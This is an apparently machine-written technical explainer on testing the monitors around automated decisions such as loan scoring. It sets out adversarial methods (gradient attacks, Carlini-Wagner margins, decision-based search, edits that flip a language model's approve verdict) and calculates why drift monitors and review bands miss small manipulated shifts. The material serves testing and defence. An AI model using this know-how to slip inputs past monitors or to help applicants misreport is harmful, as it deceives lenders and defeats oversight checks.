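# Boundary-probing inputs as a test of the monitors around automated decisions

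## Automated decisions, borderline cases and the monitors around them

A boundary-probing input is a synthetic case that a tester has altered until an automated decision about it flips, for example from reject to approve. Testers send such cases through a decision pipeline to learn whether the checks around it raise an alarm. The method suits any system in which software gives each case a score and the decision depends on whether the score is above or below a cut-off. Lenders handle loan applications this way, and spam filters, malware scanners and many fraud checks work the same way.

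Cases close to the cut-off get most of the attention because they need the least alteration to change the decision. An applicant who falls just short of approval might only have to round up their income, while one who falls far short would have to invent very different finances.

### One application through the pipeline

A loan application form lists the applicant's income, debts, home ownership and purpose for the loan. Software converts the form, together with credit records, into a fixed list of numbers called features. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) used nearly 400,000 loans from the US platform Lending Club, each with 28 features. They coded the loan term (36 or 60 months) as 0 or 1 and rescaled quantities such as income to run from 0 to 1.

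A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one of a fixed set of categories, which is the textbook definition that Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, give. Here the categories are approve and reject. Most classifiers reach the category by way of a score. Write x for the features of one application and s(x) for its score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the borrower is to repay. The pipeline compares the score with a threshold t:

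approve if s(x) ≥ t, and reject if s(x) < t.

The threshold is a single number, say 0.50, while the decision boundary is the set of possible applications at which the classifier switches from reject to approve. With two features, the boundary is a line that could be drawn on paper, and with 28 it is a surface in a 28-dimensional space. Raising the threshold moves the boundary, and so does retraining the model, even if the threshold stays at 0.50.

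A borderline case is one whose score lies close to the threshold. In the simplest models, a small gap in the score also means a small gap in the features. Logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, adds up the features with fixed weights to get a total z, then computes the score as 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With a threshold of 0.5, the boundary lies at z = 0. A score of 0.45 corresponds to a z of about −0.20 and a score of 0.10 to a z of about −2.20, so an applicant at 0.10 has to shift the weighted total about eleven times as far as an applicant at 0.45. This relationship is not guaranteed in neural networks, where an input whose score is far from the threshold can still have features close to the boundary.

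A lender can take five years to learn whether it was right to approve a 60-month loan, and a rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay or default. Most of the monitoring around the pipeline therefore has to rely on inputs and scores alone.

### Adversarial examples and boundary-probing inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make a classifier get it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a panda. A network labels the photograph correctly but mislabels a copy that looks identical to a human eye. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls it an evasion attack when an attacker uses such inputs against a system already in service.

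Two groups independently reported adversarial examples against neural networks in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) found them through work on computer security, described in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013 but went online in 2017. Two of the group, Šrndić and Laskov, had earlier built a detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive attack on it worked for only 0.025% of the files, which they attributed to the detector's nonlinear model. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, recall wondering whether the attack had been too crude, and the 2013 paper with Šrndić and Laskov showed that a better one also evaded nonlinear models. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. By Biggio and Roli's account, they were studying what a deep network picks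 out in an image rather than security, and expected that changing its answer would take visible changes to the object or background. They found that invisible changes were enough, with an average distortion of about 0.65% of the full brightness range in a sample of 64 photographs.

The direction of a change mattered more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Tailored changes about one-sixteenth as large brought the accuracy to zero. The researchers also found adversarial examples for every image they tried, in every network they studied, so the problem was not limited to images that were already hard for the networks to classify.

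The idea is older than 2013. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters by changing a few words while keeping the message readable. NIST traces the field back further, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an input that would flip its label, which gives an input close to the boundary. The same year, Biggio and colleagues set a limit on the amount of change and, within it, looked for the input that the classifier would get wrong with the most confidence. They did this because a defender can undo a slight crossing by adjusting the threshold a little. A boundary-probing input that stops close to the boundary, at a score of 0.52 for instance, is a just-across input. One that goes far enough for the classifier to be confident is a well-across input.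 Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples have to be minimal. They argue that minimal changes measure how sensitive a model is, but a real attacker who could make larger changes would do so.

Boundary-probing inputs and adversarial examples overlap but are not the same. A boundary-probing input has to flip the decision, but the new decision need not be wrong. If an application scored 0.48 and deserved a loan, the flip to 0.52 corrects a mistake. The flip still shows whether a monitor responds to the crossing, but it should not count as a successful deception. Honest applicants also cross the boundary. For example, someone who pays off a credit card and applies again has changed the features and earned the new score.

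Niewzwaag and colleagues pushed loan applications towards "will repay" by changing only features that an applicant could plausibly influence, such as income, debt-to-income ratio and revolving credit balance. The number of loans that their logistic regression labelled as future defaults fell from about 17,200 to about 15,900 in a test set of some 62,600, a net change of 2% of all applications. Randomly corrupting the same features instead raised the number of predicted defaults.

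The 2% figure warrants some caution. The changes could be as large as a tenth of a feature's range, and the raw data included an income of $8.7 million. Unless filtering out outliers shortened the income range a great deal, a tenth of it is far more than most applicants could misstate. Niewzwaag and colleagues also tested the models without a monitor, so they could not say whether anyone would have spotted the shift.

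### Three kinds of monitor

Some monitors around a pipeline take a group of cases as input, some take a single case, and others take the selection of cases that reaches a person.

A drift monitor is a statistical check that compares recent inputs or scores, as a group, with those from a reference period. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, lists the usual references: the model's training data, a separate reference dataset, or a validated period. The review also warns that a monitor can detect a shift in a model's outputs without knowing the right answers, but the shift does not by itself establish that the model has become worse. For example, an advertising campaign that brings in younger applicants can set off the same alarm as fraud.

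A drift monitor also cannot assess individual inputs. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested a range of methods for deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. They say that this approach cannot settle whether any given input belongs to a distribution, and that with only one new input the task becomes anomaly detection, which has its own literature and methods. They do not offer their approach as a defence against worst-case attacks.

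A single-input detector scores each input separately for uncertainty or abnormality. An input is uncertain when the classifier's output does not clearly favour one class, as with an application scored at 0.51. It is abnormal when it looks unlike the data from which the model learned, whatever its score. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) compares 16 such detectors, which it calls supervisors, and gives the example of a self-driving car that hands back control when the scene ahead is too uncertain. A single-input detector has the reverse of the drift monitor's limitation, because it handles each application alone and so cannot detect that a hundred similar ones arrived in the same week.

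A human-review gate combines a rule that sends some cases to a person with that person's judgement. The rule often relies on a review band, a range of scores around the threshold. Miller and colleagues describe the underlying idea as a rejection or "don't know" option, which lets a classifier abstain when uncertainty is large, and they criticise some published attacks for being tested on classifiers without it. A gate can fail because the rule doesn't send a manipulated case to a reviewer or because the reviewer approves it.

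NIST reports that Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial detector of phishing web pages that passed its uncertain inputs to security analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, they identified 100 adversarial examples, about 2%. The attackers had used only simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images. The count excludes any pages that the detector confidently accepted, so we cannot use it to determine how many attacks succeeded.

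### The model's boundary and true ambiguity

Cases near the threshold are only sometimes hard. The model determines where the boundary falls, and a poor model can place it among cases that any expert would find easy.

Weiss and colleagues make the distinction precise. Let P(c | x) be the probability that input x truly belongs to class c. An input is truly ambiguous if P(c | x) is above zero for more than one class. This definition does not depend on a classifier, so each new version of a model changes the boundary but cannot make an ambiguous input clear.

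If the classes are "will repay" and "will default", this definition, taken literally, makes almost every loan ambiguous, since hardly any borrower has a zero chance of either. For a lending pipeline, it is more useful to make the classes the decisions, "approve" and "reject". An application is then truly ambiguous if an expert who has the whole file and knows the lender's policy would still hesitate between the two.

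Weiss and colleagues looked at how often a classifier's uncertainty coincides with ambiguity in a standard collection of handwritten digits. They ran an off-the-shelf classifier on the 10,000 test images and took the 300 for which its output was most evenly spread over the classes. They judged only 18 of these (6%) to be possibly ambiguous, a sorting they acknowledge is subjective. Some of the other 282 were not valid digits, and some were clear digits that the model was unsure about. Digits are far easier to judge than loan files, so there is no reason to expect the same percentage in lending. Still, the result is a good reason not to read a middling score as evidence that the case itself is hard. The link is stronger in the other direction, since they expect truly ambiguous inputs to lie close to the boundary of a well-trained classifier.

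Credit models may also score an application as borderline when an expert would find it clear, because developers leave information out. Niewzwaag and colleagues dropped applicants' job titles because the field had too many distinct values and too many gaps. Without that field, a model might give 0.49 to an application that an underwriter who can read the job title would readily approve. Borrowers repaid nearly half of the loans that the models in that study labelled as future defaults, but the scores alone do not show which of those mistakes a careful expert would have avoided.

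This difference affects how a tester should interpret a reviewer's answer. Suppose a boundary-probing input starts from an application that any expert would reject, and a small misstatement moves it from 0.47 to 0.53. A reviewer who approves it has missed something. If the starting application was truly ambiguous, there may have been nothing to miss, and approval is defensible. The remedies also differ. Weiss and colleagues note that adding clear but misclassified cases to the training data improves a model, while adding ambiguous ones may not.

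### A worked example

The example throughout is a pipeline, with invented figures, that scores 10,000 applications a week and approves those at 0.50 or above. A reviewer confirms or reverses the decision on applications with scores from 0.40 to 0.60, of which there are 1,000 in an ordinary week. Each row of the table includes the lower edge of its range, so a score of exactly 0.50 counts as an approval.

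Both variants alter the same 100 applications, all of which would otherwise have scored between 0.40 and 0.50. The altered applications score between 0.50 and 0.60 in variant A, just across the threshold, and between 0.60 and 0.70 in variant B, well across it.

| Score | Decision by score | Sent to a reviewer | Share in an ordinary week | Ordinary week | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
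| 0.00–0.10 | reject | no | 15% | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 0.10–0.20 | reject | no | 15% | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 0.20–0.30 | reject | no | 12% | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 0.30–0.40 | reject | no | 8% | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 0.40–0.50 | reject | yes | 5% | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.50–0.60 | approve | yes | 5% | 500 | 600 | 500 |
| 0.60–0.70 | approve | no | 8% | 800 | 800 | 900 |
| 0.70–0.80 | approve | no | 12% | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
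| 0.80–0.90 | approve | no | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.90–1.00 | approve | no | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All | | | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The altered applications make up 1% of the week's intake and a fifth of the group they came from. Everything else stays fixed here, but in a real week the counts in every row would also vary by chance.

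## How an input is moved across a decision boundary

The change needed to move an application just across the threshold (variant A) or well across it (variant B) depends on the model. For logistic regression, a tester can calculate it by hand, and several methods for more complicated models build on the same calculation.

### A straight boundary

In logistic regression, the weighted total behind the score is z = w·x + b. Here x is the list of features, w is the list of weights, w·x is the sum of each weight times its feature, and b is a constant. The total is also the log-odds of the score, ln(s/(1 − s)). With the threshold at 0.50, the boundary is the straight line or flat surface where z = 0, and the distance from an application x to it is

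|w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The shortest way across runs along w, which means that each feature changes in proportion to its weight. Movement at right angles to w leaves z unchanged.

Suppose the model uses only income and length of credit history, both on a scale from 0 to 1, with w = (3, 4) and b = −2.85. An applicant at (0.40, 0.35) has z = 1.20 + 1.40 − 2.85 = −0.25 and a score of 0.44. Since ‖w‖ is 5, the boundary is 0.25/5 = 0.05 units away. Adding 0.03 to income and 0.04 to credit history brings z to 0 and the score to 0.50, the lowest score the pipeline approves.

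The review band ends at a score of 0.60, where z = 0.405. To leave the band, the applicant has to raise z by 0.655, a distance of 0.13. That is about 2.6 times the change needed to flip the decision. The ratio is smaller for applicants who start with lower scores. From a score of 0.30, the boundary is 0.17 away and the end of the band is 0.25 away, so the ratio is only 1.5.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) measures a change in three ways: by its straight-line length, by the largest change to any single feature, and by the number of features changed. The step above measures 0.05 by length, 0.04 by largest change and 2 by number of features. A tester who wants to alter as few features as possible would leave income unchanged and add 0.0625 to credit history.

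### Curved boundaries

A neural network's boundary usually bends, so the formula no longer gives the distance. A tester can still compute the gradient, a list of slopes at the current input, one for each feature. This requires knowing the model's structure and internal parameters, which Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) call white-box access in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*. Someone with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. A lender that tests its own pipeline normally has white-box access, unless it bought the model from a vendor who keeps the details secret.

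The search can pursue either of two goals that Szegedy's and Biggio's groups set in 2013. One is to find the smallest change that flips the decision, which gives a just-across input. The other is to find the most confident error within a budget, written ε below, which gives a well-across input if the budget is large enough.

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of fixed size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

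L is the loss, which measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label, and ∇L is its gradient. Every feature moves up or down by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. The tester chooses ε but doesn't control where the input ends up. For the applicant above, both features go up. With ε = 0.04 the score becomes 0.51, and with ε = 0.10 it becomes 0.61, which is outside the review band. For an applicant who starts at 0.30, ε = 0.10 raises the score only to 0.46, so the decision stays the same.

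Carlini and Wagner point out that this method was designed to be fast rather than to keep the altered input close to the original. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, compared it with their own method on images. For each classifier, they chose the smallest ε that fooled it on 90% of the images. Their own method needed changes about five times smaller, or more than ten times smaller on a large collection of photographs. Part of this gap arises because every image gets the same ε, so the easy ones are changed more than necessary. They also found that on some datasets no ε, however large, fooled the classifier on every image.

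Projected gradient descent replaces the single step with many small ones. As He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, set it out, the search starts from a random point within the budget around x. It then repeats

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ))),

where α is the step size and Proj moves any input that has left the budget back to its edge. Because the search computes the gradient afresh at each point, it can follow a curved boundary, and the random start makes it less likely to get stuck. If the search runs to the end, it tends to give well-across inputs. However, some versions stop as soon as the decision flips and so give just-across inputs, which means that a tester has to check the stopping rule as well as the name of the method.

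DeepFool applies the straight-boundary formula repeatedly. At each step, it replaces the curved function with its tangent at the current input and takes the shortest step to the boundary that the tangent implies. Since the steps often end on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02 to make sure the input crosses. For the applicant at 0.44, this gives a score of about 0.501, so DeepFool produces just-across inputs. It does not guarantee the smallest change, although the changes it found were small in practice.

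Carlini and Wagner's method lets the tester choose how far past the boundary the input goes. It looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ).

The first term keeps the change small, and the second pushes the input across the boundary. With two classes, f is the larger of −z and −κ, where z is now the log-odds of approval for the changed application and κ (kappa) is the confidence margin. The second term therefore falls as z rises, until z reaches κ, and then stays constant. With κ = 0 the search finds an input just across the boundary, with κ = 0.41 it aims for a score of 0.60, and with κ = 0.85 it aims for 0.70. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that still flips the decision.

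A margin is useful when something may alter the input after the tester has finished with it. *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019) describes a search for inputs that cross the boundary of a network traffic classifier. Delays on the way to the target change the timing of the traffic, which could undo a narrow crossing, so the search used a margin of 0.2 in the log-odds, equivalent to a score of 55%. A form that rounds income to the nearest thousand could do the same to a loan application that had only just crossed. Carlini and Wagner also used large margins to make inputs that fooled a second network as well as the one they were built on, which matters to an outsider who has to practise on a substitute model.

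Carlini and Wagner's experiments also support measuring distance in log-odds rather than scores. For the first 1,000 test images of two collections, the researchers moved in a straight line from each original image to its adversarial version. The network's raw output for the target class, before conversion into a score, rose almost linearly along this line (correlation above 0.9), while the score followed an S-shaped curve. A confidently rejected case can therefore move much of the way to the boundary while its score hardly changes.

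### Searching with decisions alone

Decision-based search needs only the classifier's decisions, not its gradients or scores. One version, the Boundary Attack, as described by He and colleagues, starts from a heavily changed input that the classifier already gets wrong, then brings it closer to the original while keeping the wrong decision. In lending, the starting point could be a record that the pipeline approves. If it lies 1 unit from the rejected application, a tester can try the midpoint, keep the half in which the decision changes, and repeat. Ten rounds locate the crossing to within about 0.001 units. The search then moves along the boundary to find a crossing nearer the rejected application. A later version, HopSkipJump, adjusts its step sizes to use fewer queries.

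These searches find inputs just across the boundary, because a change of decision reveals only where the boundary is. If the scores are also visible, a tester can estimate the gradient by changing each feature slightly in turn, and then use the methods above. Either approach can take many queries. A lender should run the search on a copy of the pipeline, since thousands of trial records could otherwise end up in the data that its drift monitor checks.

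Decision-based search also suits models built from decision trees, which are common in lending. Their scores stay flat over a range of inputs and then jump, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A tiny change in income can move an application's score from 0.47 to 0.62. The application's features are then just across the boundary, but its score is well past the threshold, so the tester should sort the finished inputs by score where scores are available.

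| Method | Access needed | Where the input ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | one gradient | depends on ε; it may not cross at all |
| Projected gradient descent | a gradient at every step | well across if it uses the whole budget, just across if it stops at the first flip |
| DeepFool | a gradient at every step | just across |
| Carlini and Wagner's method | a gradient at every step | just across with κ = 0, further across with a larger κ |
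| Decision-based search | decisions only, often many | just across |

How often a method succeeds depends heavily on its settings. He and colleagues compared five gradient-based methods on 11 tabular datasets. On two datasets that mix numbers with categories, the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and a close relative flipped more decisions than DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner's method. But the study gave Carlini and Wagner's method only 10 optimisation steps for each value of c, whereas its inventors had used 10,000 when they compared their own variants. It allowed the other methods budgets of up to the full range of every feature. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which method would make the best just-across inputs with a longer search.

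### Generators of boundary cases and ambiguous cases

Some test generators search for the boundary directly instead of starting with a case and a decision to overturn. Weiss and colleagues list DeepJanus, SINVAD and MANIFOLD as examples. All three depend on the model under test, so retraining it can leave the inputs they generated far from the new boundary. These inputs become boundary-probing inputs only if the tester can pair each one with an original on the other side of the boundary and determine the right decision.

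Weiss and colleagues designed AmbiGuess to generate truly ambiguous images. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short lists of numbers and rebuilds images from them. AmbiGuess picks lists that produce images that could belong to two classes, and labels each image with a probability for each class. It is designed to do this without reference to any classifier that the images will later test. In adversarial generation, by contrast, the original label must remain correct, and Weiss and colleagues count a change of the true label as a failure. AmbiGuess images are useful for testing how detectors respond to ambiguity, but they have no single right decision for an attacker to overturn.

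### Fixed and linked features in tables

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies and reports that most gradient-based attacks on tables adapt methods for images. A pixel can take almost any brightness, but a date of birth cannot change, a loan term may be only 36 or 60 months, and total debt has to equal the sum of the individual debts. Of the studies reviewed, 33 kept unchangeable features fixed, 38 kept values within their permitted types and ranges, and 28 respected the links between features, but only 13 did all three.

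An input has to move farther to cross the boundary when one of its features is fixed. If the lender gets the length of credit history from a credit bureau, the applicant at 0.44 can misstate only income. The required change is then 0.25/3 = 0.083, compared with 0.05 when both features could change.

Software often turns a categorical field such as home ownership into several columns, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for the others. A gradient step may produce 0.3 for "rents" and 0.7 for "owns", which no real application could contain. The tester then has to choose one category and check whether the decision still flips.

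When features are linked, one false entry can change several of them in the applicant's favour. Someone with an income of $50,000 and yearly debt payments of $12,000 has a debt-to-income ratio of 24%. If they report an income of $55,000, the ratio also falls to 21.8%. The simplest way to keep linked features consistent is to edit the application form and let the pipeline recalculate them.

Changes also differ in cost. Suppose that misstating credit history costs twice as much per unit as misstating income. Crossing the boundary by changing only credit history then costs 0.0625 × 2 = 0.125, while changing only income costs 0.083, even though the model gives credit history more weight. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a method by Kireev and colleagues that generalises this comparison. It assigns a cost to each allowed change between feasible records and finds the lowest-cost sequence of changes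 that leads to a different decision.

A record can look odd even when every value in it is permitted. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) shows that the fast gradient sign method produces records that visibly depart from the pattern of a standard dataset of personal records. The method's limit on the size of the change does not reflect how features normally vary together. He and colleagues measure such departures with the Mahalanobis distance, which is larger for changes that go against the usual correlations. For example, if income and spending are measured in standard deviations from the average and have a correlation of 0.9, raising both by 1 from an average record gives a distance of 1.03. Raising income by 1 and lowering spending by 1 gives 4.47, although the straight-line length of the change is the same.

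In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) tried to automate much of this. Their system first extracts rules from existing records. In a bank's marketing data, for instance, a customer the bank did not contact in an earlier campaign cannot have a known outcome from it. The system then alters the input using a version of projected gradient descent adapted to tables, and it limits the change in each numerical feature to one-thirtieth of that feature's range, a third of what Niewzwaag and colleagues allowed. It drops changes to features that contribute little to the flip, and finally uses a logic solver to repair any broken rules.

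Ben-Tov and colleagues tested two attacks on phishing-page data and measured the share of records that both fooled the model and obeyed a set of extracted rules. Repair raised that share from 3.3% to 67.1% for ordinary projected gradient descent, and from 77.7% to 87.6% for their own version. But obeying the rules is only weak evidence that a record is possible. In the bank data, rules of the same type caught 7.9% of the records that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. A newer type caught 75.1%, but about 12% of genuine records in the test data also broke at least one of those rules. A tester who discards every rule-breaking record would therefore discard some that real customers could have submitted.

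Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to turn their results into working web pages. They edited 11 real phishing pages by hand, using the altered features as instructions. They succeeded with at most six of the 11, and these looked the same as before. The newer rules did no better than changing as few features as possible. The trial was tiny, but a tester with little time could reasonably start by limiting the number of changed features and having someone who knows the data look at the results.

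### Text and verdicts without a score

A tester can change text only in discrete steps, such as replacing a word, adding a sentence or introducing a typo. Xu and colleagues note that typos can be enough to fool a text classifier. The number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, since removing "not" from "I have not repaid the loan" is a single edit that reverses the meaning.

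Suppose a lender gives an applicant's letter to a language model and asks it to answer "approve" or "reject". Although there is no score to compare with a threshold and no review band, decision-based search still works because the tester can make one edit at a time until the verdict flips. The last two versions lie on either side of the boundary. The number of edits gives a rough distance from the original letter to the boundary, as long as a person has checked that the letter still states the same facts.

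Language models can also give different answers to the same text, so a flip may be due to chance. A tester should submit both the original and the edited letter many times. If 60 of 100 runs approve, the approval rate is 0.60, with a standard error of about 0.05. With only 10 runs, the standard error would be about 0.15, too large to tell 0.60 from 0.50. The approval rate can take the place of a score, so that a letter approved in 55% of runs is just across the boundary and one approved in 98% is well across it.

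The approval rate has limits as a substitute. It measures how consistent the model is, not how likely the borrower is to repay. If the lender has set up the model to always give the same letter the same answer, the rate will be 0 or 1 even for a letter on the boundary. Some providers also report the probability of the word "approve". But if the model writes out its reasoning first, that probability depends on the reasoning it happened to produce, and another run could reach the opposite verdict with equal confidence. The lender could also ask the model for a confidence figure, but would have to compare such figures with actual results before relying on them.

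### Manipulation and genuine improvement

A test input counts as manipulated only if it flips the pipeline's decision without changing the right one. In Miller and colleagues' account of evasion attacks, the new decision must differ from the one people would agree on, and the attacker must know the true class in advance. They object that in one published attack on handwritten digits, the altered images were counted as successes even though some had become ambiguous to people too.

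In tabular data, a single edit can change the right decision. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed", after which a lender would probably be right to reject the application. Just 6 of the 53 studies in their review took steps to keep the right decision the same. Kireev and colleagues argue that this requirement does not suit tabular data. In their view, an attack is a real threat if the attacker gets what they want with a feasible record, even if the true label changes.

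Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate the record from the person it describes. Suppose an applicant owes $12,000 on credit cards and reports $2,000. An expert who reads only the form may be right to approve it, so the record's apparent label has changed, as Kireev and colleagues allow. An expert who knew about the other $10,000 would reject the applicant, so the right decision about the person has not changed. If the applicant pays off $10,000, the right decision may change to approval, even if they paid only to get approved. The distinction matters less in fraud detection, because a fraudster who changes a payment from €100 to €101, another of Dyrmishi and colleagues' examples, is still committing fraud.

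*Strategic Classification* (Hardt and colleagues, 2016) models misreporting mathematically. A lender announces its classifier, and applicants change their features if approval is worth more to them than the change costs. The right decision still depends on the original features, so no change counts as an improvement. In the two-feature example, suppose approval is worth the cost of moving 0.10 units. Everyone with an original score of at least 0.38 would then cross the threshold. The lender could respond by raising the threshold to 0.62, which only people with original scores of at least 0.50 could reach by moving 0.10 units or less. But an applicant with an original score of 0.55 would then have to misreport to get a loan they deserve.

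Flipping a decision can merely correct a model's mistake, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. Testers can avoid such flips by starting with applications that the pipeline rejects and that an expert with the full file would also clearly reject.

Two applicants can also end up with identical features, one by repaying a debt and the other by hiding it. They get the same score, so a monitor that receives only features and scores cannot tell them apart. An alarm would be correct for the applicant who hid the debt and false for the one who repaid it. The tester therefore has to store both the true facts and the submitted facts for each case, and decide from the true facts whether the applicant should get the loan.

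## Drift monitors that compare whole distributions

Drift monitors compare one batch of applications with an earlier one, so they can detect manipulation only if it changes the batch as a whole. The size of the change needed to trigger an alert depends on how the operator measures it and where they set the threshold.

### From a reference period to an alarm

The operator first chooses the reference data to compare new cases with. In credit scoring this is usually the data used to build the model, but some software updates the reference as new cases arrive. Seldon's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov data drift detector on CIFAR-10*, a tutorial for a monitoring library, shows with images how updating the reference can stop later alarms. The detector flagged a random sample of training images as different from the reference, then added them to it. When another sample of training images arrived, the detector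 raised no alarm. A lender whose software updates the reference this way could likewise stop getting alarms about a manipulation that continues every week.

The next step is to reduce each case to something simple enough to compare, either its score or its individual features. There are good reasons to monitor both. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) that two features can shift in ways that push the predicted risk in opposite directions, leaving the average prediction unchanged.

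Testing more features raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of 28 independent features had a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one would set off an alarm in 76% of ordinary weeks. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers each feature's false-alarm rate to 0.18%.

Finally, the monitor computes a distance between the two batches and compares it with an alert level. The operator can take this level from a rule of thumb or calculate a critical value, the distance that chance alone would exceed in, say, 5% of ordinary periods. The operator can find this value by simulating many ordinary weeks from the reference proportions. du Pisanie and colleagues report that both approaches are widely criticized. Rules of thumb lack a statistical justification, while critical values become so small in large samples that trivial differences exceed them.

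An alarm also needs interpretation. In another example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender runs credit checks on the whole population for a marketing campaign. Every applicant then has one more recent credit enquiry on file and may look riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. The monitor cannot distinguish this change in measurement from a change in the applicants.

### The population stability index

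The population stability index (PSI) is the usual distance in credit scoring. It divides the scores, or the values of a feature, into ranges and compares the share of cases in each:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(pⱼ / qⱼ),

where qⱼ is the share of reference cases in range j and pⱼ is the share of recent cases. Each term is zero if the shares are equal and positive otherwise, so increases and decreases cannot cancel out.

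In variant A of the worked example, 100 of 10,000 applications move from the 0.40–0.50 range to the 0.50–0.60 range. The first range falls from 5% of the total to 4%, which contributes −0.01 × ln(0.04/0.05) = 0.0022. The second rises from 5% to 6% and contributes 0.0018, for a PSI of about 0.004. In variant B, the applications move to the 0.60–0.70 range, which already holds 8% of the total. Adding one percentage point there is a smaller relative increase, so the PSI is lower, about 0.003.

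Lenders usually treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change. For the PSI to reach 0.1, about 417 of the 500 applications in the 0.40–0.50 range would have to move in variant A, and about 427 in variant B. The monitor would therefore not raise an alert even if four out of five rejected applicants in the review band had cheated to get approved.

The choice of ranges can make the PSI even less sensitive. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that lenders often form groups of similar size rather than similar width. With ten groups of equal size, the scores from 0.40 to 0.60 would form a single group in this pipeline, because they account for 10% of an ordinary week. All the movement in variant A would stay inside that group, so the PSI would be exactly zero.

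More data would not help a monitor with an alert level of 0.1, because the PSI settles near 0.004 if the manipulated share stays at 1%. A lower alert level would help. If chance is the only source of variation, two ordinary weeks of 10,000 applications give a PSI above about 0.0034 only 5% of the time. Both variants would usually exceed that level, since random variation in the counts adds about 0.002 to the PSI on average. But ordinary weeks also differ because of paydays, seasons and advertising, so a monitor set this low could fire constantly.

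### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic does not need ranges. Let F(z) be the share of cases with a score of at most z. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max |F_recent(z) − F_reference(z)|, taken over all z.

In an ordinary week, 55% of applications score below 0.50. In both variants 54% do, so D is 0.01. It cannot be larger, because D never exceeds the share of cases that moved. D also does not measure how far they moved, so the two variants give the same result.

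For samples of n and m cases, the 5% critical value is about 1.36 · √((n + m)/(nm)). For two weeks with 10,000 applications each, this is 0.019, nearly twice the shift in the example. Two ordinary weeks differ by about 0.012 on average through chance alone. Someone would have to move about 193 applications for the shift by itself to reach the critical value. If the lender tests 28 features with the Bonferroni correction, the critical value for each rises to about 0.026.

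A larger sample does help here. With about 37,000 applications in each period, a 1% shift would equal the critical value, so a lender could compare months instead of weeks, but only if the manipulation continues. If it lasts one week, a four-week window dilutes the altered applications to 0.25% of the total, well below the critical value of about 1.0%. The altered applications make up a much larger share of the cases close to the threshold.

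### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares cases in pairs. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are. In their comparison of drift tests, Rabanser and colleagues used

κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ),

which is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as they grow farther apart. They set σ to the median distance between cases. The squared discrepancy is then

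MMD² = (average κ between reference cases) + (average κ between recent cases) − 2 × (average κ between a reference case and a recent case).

If the two batches come from the same distribution, cases are as similar across the batches as within them, and MMD² is close to zero. To find the critical value, the operator can shuffle the cases between the two batches many times and recompute MMD² after each shuffle.

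MMD's main advantage over separate KS tests is that it can use all the features at once. For example, high incomes might start to appear alongside short credit histories while the overall distributions of income and credit history stay the same. Separate tests on the two features would miss this change, but MMD can detect it.

A change that affects only a small share of cases is still hard to detect. If 1% of cases move, MMD² is one ten-thousandth of what it would be if that group made up all of both batches. If σ = 0.3, which is close to the median distance between scores in this pipeline, and each altered application moves from the middle of its old range to the middle of its new one, MMD² is about 0.000007 in variant A and 0.000025 in variant B. The second figure is almost four times the first because the kernel depends on how far the scores moved, but both are well below the critical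 value.

| Distance between the scores of two weeks | Variant A | Variant B | 5% critical value | Customary alert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, ten ranges of equal width | 0.0041 | 0.0034 | about 0.0034 | 0.1 |
| PSI, ten groups of equal size | 0 | 0.0020 | about 0.0034 | 0.1 |
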